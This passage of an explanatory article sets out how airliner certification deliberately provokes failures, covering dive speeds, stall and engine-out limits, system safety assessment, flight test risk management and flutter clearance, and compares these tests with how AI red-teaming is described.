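# Failure-seeking tests in airliner certification, compared with AI red-teaming

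## What airliner certification tests, and the claimed contrast with AI testing

Type certification is an aviation authority's approval of an aircraft design, granted after the maker has shown that the design meets the airworthiness rules. An airline cannot put a new type into service without it. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union, and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) in the United Kingdom. Some of the evidence comes from flights and ground runs in which a crew deliberately puts an airplane in hazardous conditions. They shake the structure at speeds no airline pilot should reach, slow down until the wing can no longer hold the airplane up, cut an engine, or stop a fully loaded airplane from takeoff speed on worn brakes.

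AI companies run tests that sound similar, called red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards or make it behave harmfully. People who compare the two fields tend to describe their tests as opposites, saying that aviation tests show that an aircraft meets a known requirement, while red-teamers look for failures that nobody has yet listed. How accurate this contrast is depends a good deal on what the aviation tests consist of.

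### Who shows what to whom

The company applying for a type certificate, called the applicant, does most of the certification work. The US procedure is in part 21 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), much of which is republished on the website CustomsMobile. Anyone may apply. An application for a transport category aircraft, the class that includes airliners, lasts five years unless the FAA agrees to a longer period. eCFR's *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations* requires the applicant to meet the rules in force on the day it applies, and a project that overruns its time has to meet newer ones. If the design has a novel feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, which bind the applicant like any other requirement.

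The applicant tests the airplane before the FAA does. Before the official flight tests, it must show that the airplane meets the structural requirements, that it has finished the necessary ground tests, and that the airplane matches the drawings. It must also have given the FAA a report on its own flight tests, which for an airliner the applicant's test pilot signs. FAA pilots therefore already have the applicant's results when they make a certification flight. The repair-station trade association ARSA reprints the regulation that lists these requirements in its *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2025).

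The applicant and the authority also have different legal roles, with the applicant *showing* compliance and the authority *finding* it. In *Applicant's Showing of Compliance and Certifying Statement of Compliance* (2011), the FAA tells companies that its findings do not relieve them of the duty to show compliance, and that someone with authority over the project must sign a statement certifying that the company has met every applicable requirement.

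Before it issues the certificate for an airplane, the FAA must also conclude that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for its category. This finding does not correspond to any single numbered requirement, so an airplane could in principle pass every listed test and still not satisfy it.

### Ways of showing compliance

For each requirement, the applicant names a means of compliance. The FAA's examples are analysis, tests (in flight, on the ground or otherwise), design similarity, exemptions, and cases where some other feature gives an equivalent level of safety. Analysis means calculation, such as working out the load on a wing spar in a gust. A ground test might bend a complete wing in a rig. To use similarity, the applicant argues that a part is close enough to an approved one for the earlier evidence to apply, as when a maker lengthens a fuselage and keeps the landing gear.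 The UK CAA's *Appendix A to AMC 21.A.15(b) Means of compliance codes* sorts the options into ten codes, four of which are tests, including simulation.

A good deal of certification involves no testing of the airplane, and much of the testing is undramatic. Michael O'Connor, a flight test engineer, wrote in Breaking Defense (2023) that most of the day-to-day job is systems testing, which checks that equipment works and is safe to use, and that this work looks nothing like films in which daring pilots push aircraft to their physical limits.

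The rules on how an airliner flies allow less reliance on analysis alone. Under 14 CFR 25.21, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 25.21*, the applicant must show compliance by tests on an airplane of the type, or by calculations "based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". It must do so at each appropriate combination of weight and center of gravity, and must also investigate any other probable combination whose result it cannot reasonably infer from those it has tried. During the test, the crew must hold critical quantities, such as weight, airspeed, power and wind, within set tolerances. The FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018) describes acceptable methods.

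### The flight envelope and its speeds

The flight envelope is the set of combinations of speed, altitude, weight and load within which an aircraft is approved to fly. A slice of it appears as a closed shape on a chart with speed along the bottom and altitude up the side. At the left edge, the airplane is too slow for its wing to carry it. At the right edge, the air pushes on the structure harder, and in more complicated ways, than the designers have allowed for. Test crews have to fly to the edges, and in some directions past them, because the authority wants a margin between where airline pilots may fly and where the airplane stops being safe.

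Six speeds mark the parts of the flight envelope that matter for the failure tests. The example here is an imaginary twin-engine airliner that weighs 70 tonnes at takeoff and has a wing area of 125 square meters.

At the fast end, the maximum operating limit speed (VMO) "may not be deliberately exceeded in any regime of flight" outside authorized test or training flights, according to 14 CFR 25.1505, as reproduced by CustomsMobile. The European text, in EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* and the rule after it, is almost word for word the same. The design dive speed (VD) is the highest speed engineers design the structure for, and the demonstrated dive speed (VDF) is the highest that test pilots reach. VMO must be far enough below both to make it "highly improbable" that an airline crew exceeds them by accident. At high altitude, where the speed of sound matters more than the force of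 the air, crews use Mach numbers for the same limits, abbreviated MMO, MD and MDF.

The rule on design speeds, in the edition held by GovInfo (2012), lets an applicant either keep the design cruising speed at no more than 0.8 of VD or justify a smaller margin. Suppose the imaginary airliner has a design cruising speed of 340 knots and its maker sets VMO at the same figure. Under the first option, VD must be at least 340 ÷ 0.8 = 425 knots, which is 85 knots above VMO. Suppose also that its pilots reach 420 knots in the test dive.

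At the slow end is the stall speed. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and for steady flight the speed at which that happens follows from

$$V_S = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{\rho\, S\, C_L}}$$

where *W* is the airplane's weight as a force, *ρ* the density of the air, *S* the wing area and *C_L* the most lift the wing can make, as a coefficient. With takeoff flaps giving a *C_L* of 2.4 in sea-level air, the 70-tonne airplane stalls at about 119 knots. At 55 tonnes it stalls at about 105.

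The minimum control speed (VMC) is the lowest speed at which the pilot can still keep control after the critical engine (the one whose loss is worst) suddenly fails. When one engine stops, the thrust of the other swings the nose sideways, and the pilot uses the rudder to counter it. An older edition of the FAA's *Flight Test Guide* explains that this depends on aerodynamic force, which weakens as the airplane slows. Suppose the imaginary airliner's VMC is 112 knots at both 70 and 55 tonnes. At 70 tonnes, the wing stalls at 119 knots, before the pilot runs out of rudder. At 55 tonnes, the pilot runs out of rudder at 112 knots, while the wing is still flying. A test at the heavy weight alone would miss this, which is one reason the rules require so many combinations.

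The decision speed (V1) is the speed by which a pilot abandoning a takeoff must start to stop the airplane. Above V1, the remaining runway may be too short to stop on, so the crew takes off even if an engine has failed.

| Speed | What it marks | Imaginary airliner (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| VMC | Lowest speed for control after the critical engine fails | 112 |
| Stall speed | Wing can no longer carry the airplane (70 tonnes, takeoff flaps) | 119 |
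| V1 | Last moment to begin a stop on the runway | 140 |
| VMO | Limit for airline pilots | 340 |
| VDF | Highest speed in the test dive | 420 |
| VD | Highest speed in the structural design | 425 |

The figures are invented, apart from the 0.8 ratio and the stall formula, and they leave out small differences between the airspeeds shown on the instruments and the corrected airspeeds designers use.

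### The contrast, and who draws it

The claims about aviation testing and those about AI testing mostly come from different writers. The fullest recent account of the aviation side is by Paul Alp, an aviation lawyer whom Microsoft asked to study his field for a project on lessons for AI testing. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* (2025), Alp lists four purposes of testing: to help develop a design, to verify that it works and is robust, to demonstrate compliance to an authority, and to check that each aircraft built matches the design. He writes that testing is "closely linked to showing compliance" and remains a "centerpiece" of it, although some features need no test. The third purpose supports the idea of aviation testing as demonstration, but the first two do not, because checking robustness during development is already a kind of looking for weaknesses.

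Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* groups civil aviation with medicines and nuclear power as fields with strict testing before release, which gives strong assurance but is slow to adapt. It contrasts them with cybersecurity and bank stress tests, where testing may serve more to produce "actionable insights about risk" than to trigger enforcement. AI has no settled place in either group, and Microsoft grants that no analogy fits it perfectly. Alp's law firm, Adams &amp; Reese (2025), describes his paper as arguing that the aviation regime only looks rigidly prescriptive and in practice gives companies a lot of room in how they show compliance.

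*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, draws the contrast more sharply. In it, the lack of verifiable risk thresholds in AI governance "stands in stark contrast" to aerospace, where engineers can check deterministic code against strictly defined requirements and a flight-control function may fail no more than once in a billion hours. But this example concerns software assurance and has little bearing on what happens when a crew puts a real aircraft into a dive.

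The slides *To Certify or Qualify AI* (Krueger, Wortham and Szajnfarber, 2025) contrast two kinds of testing within aviation. Authorities certify an aircraft by having it tested in every potential operating environment, expecting its operators to stay within the operating envelope. They qualify a pilot by testing the pilot's judgment in a sample of "the infinite possible scenarios" of flying. The slides leave open whether an AI system is more like the aircraft or the pilot.

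In the claimed contrast, AI testers do not know where to look for failures. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which treats AI red-teaming as an offshoot of the older practice in cybersecurity, says it is "often unclear how to go about finding" failures that emerge only in rare or critical situations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses "open-ended red teaming" as its yardstick for whether a developer looks for unknown risks. One framework scored zero on that count. It provided for red-teaming by human experts, but not explicitly to find unknown risks, so even AI red-teaming is not always an open-ended search.

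Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, come closest to directly contrasting type certification with red-teaming. Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, they point out that an aviation authority approves a particular design under particular requirements, and that no standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle. They say AI red-teamers probe a general model for harmful outputs without specifying the context in which those outputs would count as harm, so the results cannot support a safety requirement. But they also think the developers who borrowed the term probably had in mind boundary or stress testing, an established engineering technique that tries edge cases that may lead to "unknown failure modes". If they are right, engineers in safety-critical fields were already searching for unknown failures,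 and AI red-teaming lacks a requirement to test against. Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, start from a similar point in *AI Red Teaming* but view red-teaming more favorably, concluding that it belongs within software engineers' existing test and evaluation practice.

### Three kinds of test

"Demonstrating" and "hunting" are too loose to settle this because they conflate a test's purpose with the testers' method. Three narrower terms help.

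A **demonstration** is a test meant to show that a system meets a stated requirement under stated conditions. For example, a crew might fly the imaginary airliner at 70 tonnes to show that it climbs steeply enough on one engine.

In a **bounded failure search**, testers choose a kind of failure, a limit and a pass criterion in advance, then provoke that failure up to the limit. An AI version might give a team forty hours to extract instructions for one specified weapon, with a written standard for what counts as success.

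In an **open-ended failure search**, the testers do not fully specify beforehand either the kinds of failure to look for or the end point. For example, they might be told to "spend a month with this model and report whatever worries you."

The difference is clearest when a test finds no failure. A clean demonstration shows that the system met the requirement in the conditions tested. A clean bounded search shows that a particular failure did not appear below a particular limit, given how hard the testers tried. A clean open-ended search gives much weaker assurance, because these testers with these methods may have missed something. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this problem among the challenges of red-teaming. A bounded search with a pass criterion can also serve as a demonstration if the applicant has to show that a failure does not happen.

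Section 23.629 of title 14, an old American rule for small airplanes, dealt with flutter, a vibration in which the airflow puts energy into a flexing structure faster than the structure loses it. Flutter can break a wing or tail within seconds. The rule was in part 23, which covered normal, utility, acrobatic and commuter airplanes, while airliners come under part 25. ChanRobles' *14 C.F.R. § 23.629 Flutter* preserves the rule's text with amendments from October 1978 to February 1996. In that text, the applicant had to fly flutter tests to show that the airplane was free of flutter. The first thing those tests had to show was that the crew had made "proper and adequate attempts to induce flutter" at speeds up to VD.

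The FAA later replaced part 23 with shorter, performance-based rules, which took effect in August 2017.

The rest of the paragraph required that vibration at VD still die away with a proper margin, and that the rate at which it died away (the damping) not drop sharply as the airplane neared that speed. An applicant who also relied on calculation had to carry it to 1.2 times VD, 20% above the highest speed the pilots had to fly. These rules fit the picture of a known requirement and a demonstration that the airplane meets it. The quoted clause fits less well because it required the testers to try to cause flutter. A crew that simply flew smoothly up to VD and saw no flutter would not have complied. The paragraph did not specify how hard the crew had to try, and left the applicant and the FAA to settle what was "proper and adequate".

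## Choosing the failures to test and the limits of each test

Before test flights, the applicant has to settle which failures to provoke and how far to take each one. The old small-airplane flutter rule left part of that to negotiation. The airliner rules leave less to negotiate because they base the list of failures on a safety analysis and the speed of the fastest test on a calculation.

### How engineers draw up the list

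In a system safety assessment, engineers begin with the functions the airplane has to perform, such as steering, braking and showing the pilots their airspeed. For each function, they ask what would happen if the airplane lost it, performed it without a command, or gave the crew false information about it. They call each answer a failure condition and sort the conditions by how much harm they would do. Under 14 CFR 25.1309, the more harmful a condition is, the rarer it must be.

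The current wording comes from the FAA rule *System Safety Assessments*, which took effect on September 26, 2024. The rule sets out three classes of harm and states in words how rare each must be. Engineers take the corresponding figures from guidance. The last column of the table applies those figures to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in all.

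| Class | Effect | Must be | Usual ceiling per flight hour | Events expected in the fleet's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 | 600 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million | 6 |
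| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion | 0.06 |

The numbers fit the definition fairly well. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the entire life of all airplanes of the type, and an expected 0.06 events is about a 6% chance of seeing it once. The limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of that to airplane systems, and divided the tenth among an assumed hundred catastrophic conditions.

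At this stage of certification, engineers search for possible failures on paper. The search is fairly open because they have no complete list to check off, and a failure condition that nobody thinks of gets no class, probability or test. The classes also depend on what engineers expect pilots to do when something breaks, which is where the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX went wrong.

### Hidden failures

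Some failures, which the FAA calls latent, give no sign when they happen. A backup valve can stick and go unnoticed for months because no flight has needed it. The FAA's older rules allowed it to certify an airplane on which one latent failure, combined with a second failure, could cause a catastrophe.

Averages can hide this risk. Suppose a valve on the imaginary airliner sticks unnoticed about once in a million hours, a certain pipe bursts once in ten million hours, and the airplane is lost if the pipe bursts while the valve is stuck. Mechanics check the valve every 10,000 hours, so the chance that it is stuck grows from zero just after a check to about 1 in 100 just before the next, and averages 1 in 200. Multiplying that average by the rate of burst pipes gives one catastrophe in two billion hours, which is inside the limit. But on the last flights before each check, there is a 1% chance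 that the valve is already stuck and a burst pipe would destroy the airplane.

For pairs of failures like this one, the 2024 rule requires the applicant to show that adding another layer of protection is impractical, that the catastrophe is still remote once the valve is stuck, and that the chance of the hidden failure is no more than 1 in 1,000. The imaginary design does not meet the last requirement. Its maker could meet it by having mechanics check the valve every 1,000 hours, an inspection that would become a mandatory part of the airplane's maintenance.

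The FAA first proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to every hidden failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, unless the applicant could show that meeting it was impractical. The avionics maker Garmin objected that the limit would apply even where four or five separate things had to go wrong together. The agency then made the limit binding only for catastrophes that need just two failures, and moved the broader version into guidance. In other cases, the applicant has to remove the hidden failure where practical or else shorten the time it can go unnoticed. EASA had adopted similar criteria in January 2020, so American manufacturers that sell in Europe were already meeting them.

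### Failures that probability cannot remove

For several kinds of failure, the FAA does not accept a calculation that the failure will almost never happen as a reason to leave it off the list.

The broadest requirement is that no single failure, however rare the applicant believes it to be, may result in a catastrophic condition. The FAA also counts multiple failures as one if the applicant cannot show that they are independent, so two pumps that a single batch of bad fluid could ruin do not count as two layers of protection. The 2024 rule applies the same principle to systems that affect the loads on the structure. Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's aviation authority wanted the rule to exclude single failures that an applicant had shown to be extremely improbable, but Boeing agreed with the FAA that it should include them.

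Flutter is a more specific case. On many airliners, hydraulic pressure holds the control surfaces stiff against the air, and a surface that loses pressure may become free to vibrate. If each hydraulic system fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two given systems will fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours, and the applicant could dismiss the combination as too unlikely. But where the airplane depends on its flight controls for stiffness or damping, Section 25.629(d) requires the applicant to consider the loss of any two hydraulic systems, the loss of any two electrical systems, and any single failure combined with a probable hydraulic or electrical one. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), tells applicants to assume that these combinations happen "regardless of probability calculations".

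Two industry associations and the business-jet maker Gulfstream asked for an exemption where the combination was extremely improbable. The associations reasonably argued that this would reward makers for building more reliable systems. The FAA refused, partly because the requirement already reflected industry practice. The ten-billion-hour figure is also hard to trust because it holds only if the two failures are independent. One fire, or one mistake repeated by the same mechanic, could disable both systems.

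The FAA treats jammed flight controls separately because it considers numerical probabilities impractical for them. The applicant must assume that a control surface can jam at any position it normally reaches, in any phase of flight, and show that the airplane could still fly on and land. The moments just before touchdown are exempt only if the design makes a jam then as unlikely as is practical. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had recommended a stricter rule covering any deflection the surface can reach, unless the applicant showed that such a jam was extremely improbable. The FAA says its rule addresses the recommendation, but the rule covers only "normally encountered" positions, a narrower range than the NTSB requested.

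By the time flight testing starts, some failures are on the test list because of an analysis, and others because regulators decided not to trust the analysis.

### How the rules set the top speed

The outer limit for high-speed tests is based on a hypothetical upset. Under 14 CFR 25.335(b), an airplane flying steadily at its design cruising speed is upset and descends for 20 seconds along a path 7.5 degrees below its original one. The pilot then pulls up at 1.5 g, so that the wings carry one and a half times the airplane's weight. The design dive speed has to allow for the speed gained during this maneuver. The applicant may calculate that gain instead of flying the maneuver.

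A rough version of the calculation needs only gravity. In steady flight the engines balance the drag, so on the downward path the airplane accelerates under the part of its weight that points along the path:

$$\Delta V \approx g \sin(7.5^\circ) \times 20\ \text{s} = 9.81 \times 0.131 \times 20 \approx 25.6\ \text{m/s} \approx 50\ \text{knots}$$

The airplane keeps descending during the pull-up, which takes about five more seconds and adds around 6 knots. The imaginary airliner, which cruises at 340 knots, would therefore reach about 396. This estimate assumes sea-level air and leaves out two opposing effects. Drag rises with speed and slows the airplane, while the air gets denser as the airplane descends, which raises the airspeed that matters for loads.

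The upset gives one of two possible minimum margins. The other must cover gusts, jet streams, cold fronts, instrument errors and differences between individual airplanes, and the applicant must use the larger of the two. At high altitude, where Mach number governs, this second margin must be at least 0.07 Mach unless a proper analysis supports a smaller one, and it can never be less than 0.05 Mach. The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Topic 31 VDF/MDF vs. VD/MD* (2020), written by a working group of manufacturers and authorities, reports that the upset usually determines the dive speed in knots and the gusts usually determine the dive Mach number.

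The imaginary airliner's VD of 425 knots came from the simpler 0.8 ratio. If its maker had done the upset calculation, and the gust margin had come out smaller, the maker could have used a VD of 396 knots. Air pressure on the structure rises with the square of speed, so the wings and tail would have faced about 13% less pressure at VD, and the structure could have been lighter.

Engineers use calculations to check for flutter at speeds that no crew will fly. With nothing broken, they must show that the airplane is free of flutter up to 15% beyond its dive envelope, which for the imaginary airliner means 489 knots at low altitude. With a failure present, the FAA accepts a smaller envelope, which at low altitude extends to VD or 1.15 times the cruising speed, whichever is greater. For this airliner the limit is VD, 425 knots, because 1.15 times its cruising speed of 340 knots is only 391. The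 margin is smaller because an airplane with a failure is unlikely to be at its dive speed as well.

### From the dive to the airline pilot's limit

The same margins limit how fast airline crews may fly. Under 14 CFR 25.253, test crews start from any likely cruising speed up to VMO and simulate events that could speed the airplane up by accident, including gusts and passengers moving forward, which shifts the center of gravity and drops the nose. To simulate an accidental movement of the controls under the FAA's flight test guide, the pilot pushes forward until the load falls to 0.5 g, holds that for 5 seconds, and then recovers at no more than 1.5 g. In the tests that end with an overspeed warning, the pilot waits for a normal reaction time before responding. The airplane must recover without requiring exceptional skill or strength from the pilot, exceeding the demonstrated dive speed, or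 shaking so badly that the pilot cannot read the instruments.

For the push, the speed gain is easy to estimate. If the pilot takes the load down by Δ*n* for *t* seconds and then recovers with an equal increase above 1 g, then

$$\Delta V \approx \frac{\Delta n\, g^2\, t^2}{V}$$

At 340 knots (175 m/s), with Δ*n* at 0.5 and *t* at 5 seconds, the airplane would gain about 7 m/s, or 13 knots, and peak at about 353 knots.

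VMO must then be below the demonstrated dive speed by at least the minimum structural margin, or by the margin the flight tests show is necessary if that is larger. If the structural minimum is the 56 knots from the upset calculation, a demonstrated dive speed of 420 knots would allow a VMO of up to 364 knots, well above the maker's choice of 340. If a simulated upset took the airplane 90 knots past VMO before the pilot could recover, VMO would have to come down to 330 knots.

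Computers that prevent overspeed complicate this arrangement because they may keep the airplane from going as fast as the test requires. The manufacturers in the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's group argued for only a limited check of how such an airplane handles beyond its protected speeds. They said that gusts strong enough to push it past those speeds are very rare, that it would stay there for only a few seconds, and that each extra dive near the limit puts a test crew at risk. They also pointed out that an airplane flying on specially altered software differs slightly from the one passengers will fly on.

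The group proposed letting applicants disable or modify the protection for these flights and still reach the higher speeds where a particular requirement calls for it. It also proposed that applicants analyze a steeper hypothetical upset for protected airplanes, 15 degrees below the original path. FAA special conditions for such airplanes already included a version of this upset. The manufacturers' case exposes a conflict, because a limit that helps find failures can endanger the people looking for them.

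### How test crews approach the limit

The FAA's rules for managing that danger are in *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021), or Order 4040.26C. According to an FAA speaker in *Update on FAA Order 4040.26 Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management*, the first version appeared in the late 1990s in response to a 1996 accident, the last to kill an FAA flight tester. Version C is current, and the agency has been working on a successor. The order covers FAA crews and the company pilots and engineers who test on the FAA's behalf. A company may use its own process once the FAA has accepted that the process meets the same requirements.

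In a test hazard analysis, planners name the test technique, ask what could go wrong, and list the causes and effects of each hazard. They then rate the hazard's probability from "improbable" to "frequent" and its severity from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and use a grid to classify the risk as low, medium, high or avoid. A catastrophic hazard rates as high if it is "occasional" and medium if it is "remote". Here "remote" means "rarely occurs" and is a matter of judgment, which differs from its meaning in 25.1309.

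The rating determines who has to approve the plan. The project's pilot or engineer may approve a low-risk plan, a safety officer or a tester who had no part in writing it must approve a medium-risk plan, and a section manager must approve a high-risk plan. The planners rate the risk before taking precautions into account, so promised precautions do not lower the level of approval required. The order's examples of typical high-risk tests include speeds above VMO, several kinds of stall, engine cuts at low altitude and maximum-energy rejected takeoffs.

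Only then do the planners write the precautions. They must consider whether they need the test in its present form at all, since a laboratory, a simulator or a calculation might do. If the test goes ahead, they can draw on a long list of measures:

- *Build-up.* The crew approaches the dangerous condition in small steps, and qualified people check the data and update the predictions before the next one.
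- *Telemetry.* Instruments send readings to engineers on the ground, who can see a structural load or a vibration growing while the flight is still in progress. Engineers on board can do the same job from their own displays.
- *A chase plane.* A second crew flies alongside and can report what the test pilots cannot see, such as a loose panel.
- *"Knock-it-off" criteria.* The planners write down the conditions that end a test and decide beforehand who will call them out.

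Before an FAA safety board approves a high-risk test plan, it should confirm that the applicant has finished the tests required before official flights. The crew should then stay within the speeds and load factors cleared by completed structural tests and calculations.

Once the test is under way, the crew may change it only if the change stays within the approved plan, adds no risk and has everyone's agreement. Anyone in the air or on the ground may stop the test. If the risk is greater than the planners expected, the crew must stop and the planners must reassess the risk before another attempt. The FAA recommends having people from outside the project review the hazards, because in its experience they notice what the project team has missed.

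### One hazard, from analysis to test card

The 5-second push on the imaginary airliner is an example of using these pieces together. The figures and limits below are invented, but the steps follow the FAA order.

The hazard is that the airplane overspeeds until its structure fails. The planners list three possible causes: a late recovery, an unexpected tendency for the nose to keep dropping, and a pull-up so hard that it overloads the wing. The airplane and its crew would be lost, so the severity is catastrophic. No one has flown this design this way at this speed, so they rate the probability as "occasional". The risk is high, and a section manager has to approve the plan.

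To guard against these causes, the crew first flies the maneuver in a simulator, and the applicant's pilots fly it in the airplane before any FAA pilot does. The crew starts high enough to leave room for a slow recovery, carries only the people it needs, and has a chase plane nearby. The crew also takes a test card listing the steps into the cockpit. Peak speeds come from the formula above.

| Step | Starting speed (knots) | Push to | Hold | Recover at | Predicted peak (knots) |
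|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.8 g | 3 s | 1.2 g | 302 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.5 g | 5 s | 1.5 g | 315 |
| 3 | 320 | 0.5 g | 5 s | 1.5 g | 334 |
| 4 | 340 | 0.5 g | 5 s | 1.5 g | 353 |

The card lists the stopping rules below the steps. The pilot recovers at once if the speed passes 365 knots, the load leaves the range from 0.4 to 1.6 g, buffeting makes the instruments hard to read, or anyone calls "knock it off". The crew does not go on to the next step if the last peak was more than 5 knots above its prediction or the telemetry has dropped out. If the nose does not come up, the emergency procedure is to close the throttles, extend the speed brakes and pull up gently within the load limit.

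The card's limit of 365 knots protects the crew, while the rule's limit of 420 knots, the demonstrated dive speed, is part of the standard for passing. If step 3 peaks at 345 knots, 11 above the prediction, the crew stops there even though the airplane is 75 knots below the rule's limit. The airplane has not failed the requirement, but the applicant has not shown that it passes either, and the engineers have to find out why their prediction was wrong before anyone flies step 4.

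## Flutter clearance

The 5-second push stays far below the demonstrated dive speed (VDF), but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aeroelastic stability requirements*, the maker of a new airliner must fly flutter tests at speeds up to VDF. The crew shakes a structure that engineers already believe is safe, measures how quickly the vibration dies away, and looks for signs that it would stop dying away at some higher speed. The tests are not meant to make the airplane flutter.

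*A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) dates the first recorded case of flutter to 1916, when the fuselage of a Handley Page bomber twisted while its left and right elevators, which moved independently, swung in opposite directions. Engineers cured it by joining the elevators with a tube. Fast airplanes are the most susceptible, but home-built aircraft have fluttered at 55 miles per hour.

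### How a wing starts to flutter

A wing can bend up and down like a diving board, and it can twist about its own length. Each of these motions, called a mode, has a natural frequency at which the wing oscillates when disturbed. In still air, friction in the structure makes both motions die away. In flight, the air usually adds damping, because a wing moving downward meets the air at a steeper angle and gains lift, which opposes the motion.

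Flutter can occur when a wing twists and bends with timing that adds energy to the motion. A nose-up twist adds lift, and a nose-down twist reduces it. If the wing is most nose-up as it passes the middle of its swing going up, and most nose-down as it passes the middle going down, the change in lift always pushes in the direction the wing is already moving, so every cycle adds energy. If the wing is instead most nose-up at the top of its swing, the extra lift adds energy on the way up and removes the same amount on the way down. *The Question of Spontaneous Wing Oscillations* (Schlippe, 1936), a paper on work at the German manufacturer Junkers, describes the timing that adds energy as the wing's leading edge running ahead of its trailing edge.

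A simple model explains why this happens only above a certain speed. Let *x* be how far the wing has bent upward and *θ* how far it has twisted nose-up, with natural frequencies *ω_b* for bending and *ω_t* for twisting. Then

$$\ddot{x} + \omega_b^2\, x = a V^2\, \theta \qquad\qquad \ddot{\theta} + \omega_t^2\, \theta = b\, \ddot{x}$$

where *V* is the airspeed, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the wing. The term on the right of the bending equation is the extra lift from a nose-up twist, which grows with the square of speed. The corresponding term in the twisting equation comes from the wing's weight. If the center of gravity is behind the axis about which the wing twists, the rear of the wing lags when the wing accelerates upward, and the nose comes up. The model leaves out damping and several smaller forces.

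Solving for motions that repeat at a single frequency *ω* gives

$$\omega^4 - (\omega_b^2 + \omega_t^2 - abV^2)\,\omega^2 + \omega_b^2\,\omega_t^2 = 0$$

This has two solutions for *ω²*, one for each mode. As the speed rises, they move toward each other, and they meet at

$$V_F = \frac{\omega_t - \omega_b}{\sqrt{ab}}, \qquad \omega_F = \sqrt{\omega_b\,\omega_t}$$

Above *V_F*, the flutter speed, the solutions are complex numbers, which means that one combined motion dies away and the other grows. For a wing that bends at 2 cycles per second (2 hertz) and twists at 4, the model gives these frequencies:

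| Speed, as a share of flutter speed | Bending mode (Hz) | Twisting mode (Hz) | Gap (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 2.09 | 3.82 | 1.73 |
| 90% | 2.43 | 3.30 | 0.87 |
| 99% | 2.69 | 2.97 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0 |

Nearly half of the gap closes in the last tenth of the speed range. At 101% of flutter speed, each swing in this model is 37% larger than the last, so the vibration grows sixfold in two seconds. Damping makes the onset of flutter less abrupt in a real wing, to a degree that depends on the design. Some designs show warning signs well in advance, while others go from well damped to unstable within a few knots.

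The model is crude, but one of its predictions closely matches a wind tunnel test. Junkers tested a wing 60 centimeters long with natural frequencies of 8.5 and 13.3 hertz. The formula predicts flutter at 10.6 hertz, and Schlippe reports 10.7.

It also agrees with the standard advice to designers. Stiffening a wing against twisting raises *ω_t*, which raises the flutter speed. Moving weight forward reduces *b*, which also raises the flutter speed. For this reason, control surfaces such as ailerons and rudders often have balance weights ahead of their hinges. The FAA says control surfaces have historically been the most common place for flutter. In its 2024 guidance, the agency suggests designing the weights and their supports to withstand 100 times the force of gravity if the applicant has not worked out a better figure. It also tells applicants to set limits on how far repairs and new paint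 may upset the balance.

### The calculation

Engineers begin with a mathematical model of the whole airplane, which gives them the frequency and damping of each mode at each speed. They express damping as a number *g*. If *g* is 0.03, which is 1.5% of the damping that would stop the structure from swinging at all, each swing is about 9% smaller than the last, because the size of successive swings falls by a factor of

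$$e^{-\pi g}$$

The calculation has to show no flutter up to 15% beyond the dive envelope, a margin that was 20% in the American rules of the mid-1940s. The FAA's guidance also specifies how much damping the calculation should show within that range. In one common method, engineers leave out the structure's own damping and calculate only the damping from the air. Up to VD, the air must not put energy into any significant mode. Between VD and 1.15 VD, it may put in some energy, but no more than a structure with a *g* of 0.03 could absorb.

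In the other common method, engineers include the structural damping measured in full-scale tests in the calculation from the start. The total damping of each significant mode must stay above 0.03 up to VD and above zero up to 1.15 VD. If a mode has less than 0.03 at zero airspeed, engineers may use that lower figure as its limit, but never less than 0.02. In both methods, the 0.03 standard applies to calculated results.

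The engineers run the calculation for every combination of fuel and payload that the applicant wants approved, including empty tanks, and for every engine setting from idle to full thrust. They also vary the quantities they are unsure of, such as hinge wear, water trapped in a control surface, and ice. Under the guidance, they treat each control surface as free to swing on its hinge unless they show that this is extremely improbable.

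Flight-control computers can also make the structure's vibration grow, because their sensors pick it up along with the airplane's motion and the computers may respond by moving a control surface at the wrong moment. For any single feedback loop, the FAA asks for a gain margin of at least 6 decibels, so that the computer's response could double in strength before the vibration became unstable. Separately, it asks for a phase margin of at least 60 degrees in either direction, so that the response could come a sixth of a cycle early or late, which is about 56 milliseconds for a 3-hertz vibration. These margins apply up to VD and may shrink to zero at the edge of the 15% envelope.

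Some engineers would like to use such computers to prevent flutter. According to Aerospace Testing International, the European research project FLEXOP aimed in part to show certification agencies that computer-controlled ailerons could make it safe to fly above the flutter speed. An airliner built this way would depend on its software to keep it from breaking apart.

### On the ground and in the wind tunnel

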